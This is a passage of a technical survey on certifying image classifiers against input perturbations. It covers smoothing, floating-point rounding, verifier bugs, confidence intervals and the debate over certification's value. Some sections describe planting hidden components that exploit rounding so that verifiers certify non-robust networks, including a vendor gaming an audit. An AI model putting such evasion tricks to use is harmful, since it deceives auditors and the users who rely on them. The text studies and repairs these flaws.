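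The US Federal Aviation Administration published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Durand and colleagues cite it, together with EASA's guidance, as their reason for starting with an application where errors have limited consequences. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is, by its title, a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. That description fits proofs such as pixel bounds better than votes over random samples, but a standard for one kind of evidence doesn't necessarily exclude another.

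*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* calls statistical certificates insufficient where safety is critical, because they can certify an input that isn't robust. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about driving. Both papers propose deterministic methods of their own.

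## How far the guarantees reach in a deployed system

Even a certificate that satisfied a regulator would only prove that one function is robust to a specified set of input changes, usually assuming exact arithmetic. The deployed system might run a different function, round its numbers, or receive inputs changed in ways the certificate doesn't cover. Most of these gaps have known fixes, but some fixes greatly reduce certified accuracy or take a lot of computing time.

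### The certified model and the running model

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's vote over noisy copies of the input, so an engineer who certifies the vote and then deploys the faster base classifier loses the guarantee. Suppose the base classifier reads one brightness value and returns "car" between 0.500 and 0.501 and "truck" everywhere else. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, it labels 99.6% of the noisy copies of an input at 0.49 "truck", which gives the smoothed classifier a certified radius of about 0.27. But the base classifier's own answer changes when the brightness rises by 0.01.

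Even a deployed system that votes over noisy copies of the input only approximates the smoothed classifier, because the theorem applies to the vote over all possible noise. Near the edge of a certified ball, the winning class's true share of that vote may be barely above one half. If the share is 52% in a two-class task, a vote over 101 noisy copies picks the wrong class about a third of the time. With 10,001 copies, this happens about three times in 100,000.

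The same uncertainty affects attempts to refute a certificate. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022), Voráček and Hein could not reproduce an attack on smoothing from Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein's *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). They point out that if the certified class loses the vote at a nearby image, this refutes the certificate only when the margin is large enough to rule out chance, and that a search over many candidate images will eventually find one where the class loses by chance.

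A system can keep the certificate by running the vote with enough copies and abstaining when the result is close. Exact smoothing makes this more practical, since column voting needs 32 runs and quarter-turns need four. The pixel bounds of DeepG and its successors need no vote because they certify the network itself. The Lipschitz-bounded networks that Brau and colleagues describe also need no vote. They produce an answer and a certified radius in a single run, but this requires restrictions on the network's design.

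### Rounding when adding noise

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. Voráček and Hein use a tiny classifier to show how this can break smoothing. The classifier takes a brightness value x, subtracts 0.824, adds 0.824 back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it always returns class 1.

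Now suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits, and the random noise happens to be 0.0512:

| Original value | Noisy copy as stored | After subtracting 0.824 | After adding 0.824 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.824 | 0.875 | 0.051 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.0512 | −0.773 | 0.051 | 0 |

The noisy copy of 0.824 can't hold a fourth decimal place but the noisy copy of 0 can, so the last digits reveal which original value the noise was added to. At full computer precision, the classifier assigned class 1 to essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of 0.824, and the smoothing formula certified a radius of 1.26. The value 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but the classifier assigned class 1 to 46% of its noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there.

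The smoothing proof relies on nearby pictures producing nearly the same noisy copies, and rounding can destroy this overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, Voráček and Hein found a neighbour that differs by at most two grey levels per value, yet has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of being able to produce a given noisy copy of the original. They also built a classifier that smoothing certified at radius 3 on all 1,000 test pictures, although each picture had a successful attack within distance 1. A dishonest vendor could hide such a classifier in a normal network to pass an audit on a known test set.

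The repair rounds the noisy values to a fixed grid before the network receives them. The program calculates the probability of each grid level in advance, to high precision, and then uses random whole numbers to pick levels directly. Noisy copies of neighbouring pictures now lie on the same grid, so the theorem applies to the network with the rounding step in front. For the tiny classifier, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is too small to reach the value 0.

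The repair changes little for ordinary networks. In the main CIFAR-10 test, certified accuracy moved by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. That speed depends on reusing the same noise for every image, which is valid for a test set fixed in advance but not for images chosen by someone who knows the noise. Drawing fresh noise took 31.7 seconds per image.

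Levine and Feizi's splitting method doesn't have this problem, because it stores two pixel values as exactly the same number when no threshold separates them. Rounding inside the base classifier doesn't invalidate the guarantee either, because the proof allows any function as the base classifier. But the classifier must return the same output whenever it receives the same copy, and real hardware doesn't always guarantee that.

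### Rounding inside the network

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result is 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. If a class's lead depended on such a sum, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic could certify a lead of 1 where the deployed network computes a tie.

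Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to test verifiers. They planted hidden components in a digit classifier. These components reacted to the precision or order of additions and changed the network's answers. The order can depend on the hardware, software library and batch size. Each of the eight verifiers they tested, including the DeepPoly verifier that DeepG uses, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four manipulated networks.

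Rounding is a practical danger mainly when someone else supplies the weights, because normally trained networks are much less exposed to it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a program that computes in exact arithmetic but certifies 32-bit networks. For normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then altered a CIFAR-10 network by adding large constants that would nearly cancel in exact arithmetic. The network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%.

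Murray repairs the margin argument by adding an allowance for rounding. The lead must exceed

L·ε + e,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead, ε is the radius, and e bounds the combined rounding error at the picture and anywhere within ε of it. On MNIST this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, though measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment brought it back to 27.5%. In 64-bit arithmetic the allowance cost nothing, and in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no pictures at all. A manufacturer that switches a network to 16 bits for speed would lose these certificates.

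DeepPoly's certification rate fell even more on the same CIFAR-10 network, from 41.3% of images in 64-bit arithmetic to 3.0% once Murray included most of the 32-bit rounding error.

Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order, precision and rounding of every operation in the deployed system and having the verifier follow them exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead examines tools that verify the program code directly. It describes an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. According to Murray, such tools still handle only small networks.

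The certifier's own code can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two programming errors in a published Lipschitz certifier. They rescaled an ordinary MNIST network's weights, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged, and the certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Geometric verifiers face the same risk, since Durand and colleagues found a term missing from their camera-motion code.

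Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and proving its code correct with a program verifier. It certified 95.74% of MNIST images, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. The proof doesn't cover rounding in the network, so Murray's later allowance for that rounding was necessary.

### Sixty-five certified pictures out of a hundred

DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees. The 65 proofs are not in doubt, but 100 pictures give only a rough estimate of the share that the method would certify among all pictures from the same source. The Clopper–Pearson bound, applied on both sides, gives these ranges:

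| Certified | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 65 of 100 | 55% to 74% |
| 325 of 500 | 61% to 69% |
| 6,500 of 10,000 | 64% to 66% |

Testing more pictures narrows the range, but this is practical only if the method is fast enough. At 1.9 seconds per picture, Super-DeepG would need a little over five hours for 10,000 pictures. TSS takes 39 minutes per ImageNet picture, so even its test on 500 pictures would take nearly two weeks on one graphics card.

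Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods perform equally well, especially if both used the same pictures. For scaling, DeepG certified 69 pictures and Super-DeepG 75. If the 75 include all of the 69, then only Super-DeepG certified the remaining six. If either method were equally likely to be the one that certified each of those six, the same method would certify all six only once in 32 cases.

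Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certified accuracy over a whole distribution of images is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the certified distance. The result assumes that the true label never changes within that distance. The bound applies only to images from that distribution, which a new camera or a different season can change. If the distribution changes, neither the estimate of certified accuracy nor its confidence interval applies.

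### Certifying each new picture

A certified accuracy of 65% measured before deployment doesn't certify any picture that arrives afterwards. The system can run the certification method on every new picture and act only on certified answers. Mangal and colleagues prove that this works for pixel changes, as long as the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's change.

Quarter-turns are reversible, so the same reasoning applies to them. It fails for rotations by other angles, so Fischer and colleagues had to reconstruct the possible original images.

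Time is the other obstacle. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves 33 milliseconds to check each one. Murray's Lipschitz check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, and the interval verifier of Yang and colleagues takes less than half a millisecond for a rotated digit. Super-DeepG takes 1.9 seconds for a small colour picture, which is too slow, and so is ordinary smoothing with 100,000 runs. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is most useful when training prepares the network for a fast check.

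The system also needs a plan for images without a certificate. Based on Super-DeepG's results on CIFAR-10 rotations, it might have to pass up to 35% of images to a person or a backup system. An attacker could raise that share by sending images that fail certification.

### Changes missing from the specification

Separate certificates for two kinds of change don't cover the two applied together. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5, the worst rotation in the range lowers the lead by 0.3, and the worst brightness change also lowers it by 0.3. Either change alone leaves a lead of at least 0.2, but together they could leave −0.1. A certificate for the combination requires a proof over both parameters, as in the joint certificates in TSS.

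Lighting and occlusion leave similar gaps. A certificate for brightness and contrast usually assumes the whole picture changes in the same way, but a shadow darkens only part of it. Column voting covers any content inside one patch of the stated size, but not a second patch elsewhere.

The guarantee also depends on the interpolation rule. In the earlier example of a 10-degree rotation, bilinear interpolation gave the pixel at (3, 1) a value of 132.5. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest original pixel, gives it 200. The DeepG-style bounds for that pixel were computed for bilinear interpolation and end near 133, so they exclude the nearest-neighbour value. The specification should therefore name both the interpolation rule and the padding, which affected the results of Durand and colleagues.

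A tilted camera follows neither rule, because each sensor pixel directly measures the light that falls on it. One remedy is to certify a small ball around every rotated picture, as Li and colleagues did with an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. However, the difference between 132.5 and 200 is 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in this one pixel alone is more than five times that radius.

Pixel-change certificates also have gaps, because an attacker may use a different distance from the one in the proof. Cullen and colleagues give a general formula for this mismatch. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by two grey levels, but not by three.

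Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can formally specify every change that preserves a picture's meaning. A second network could judge whether two pictures are similar, but an attacker could fool that network too, and the certificate would no longer be sound. They therefore defend robustness to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement, and note that methods for rotations build on the same techniques. This is a good reason to certify a limited set of changes, but the certificate gives no assurance about changes outside that set.

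### The dispute over the value of certification

Mangal and colleagues defended certification in 2023, but acknowledged that its practical impact was unclear and that few developers used it. They mainly argue that defences without proofs keep failing because researchers design them against known attacks, and stronger attacks then break them. A certificate ends this cycle for the changes it covers, because it also holds against attacks not yet invented.

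They also argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to ε exists. For at least one such classifier, a simple Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to the nearest change of class. But the result doesn't show that training can find such a classifier, and the CIFAR-10 network in the studies by Tobler and Murray, trained for this kind of check, classifies only 57.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

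Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A user who hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. Attackers can also use published radii to narrow their search. A user can't judge whether a radius of 2 is large without knowing how far away pictures of other classes typically lie. Buyers can't easily compare methods, because papers rarely report time, memory and parallel computing needs on a common basis.

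In response to the objection that partial protection is better than none, they accept that it can help but expect the language of guarantees to make users complacent. They base this on a comparison with privacy guarantees, not a study of people who use certified models. They recommend restricting access to certificates, building shared and audited software, and testing on data closer to real applications, which would address their objections without abandoning certification.

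They go too far in suggesting that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. With an incomplete verifier, a missing certificate may only mean that the bounds were loose, as with the 12 digits that DeepG certified once it used narrower pieces.

The two papers also contain theorems that seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues prove that a picture with a certificate is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the picture. Suppose the network reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit, with a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker can change a picture by at most 0.5, the network must have misread the original sign as well. If the attacker can change it by 1.0, the network may have read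 the original correctly, and the attack can't be detected from the certificate.

Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee when the attacker's limit is known, but disagree that users can know this limit in practice. An attacker with access to the image file faces no physical limit on how far they can change its pixels. For a camera on a rigid mount, an engineer can measure how far the mount tilts and certify the network for that range, although the proof must also accurately model the images the camera produces.
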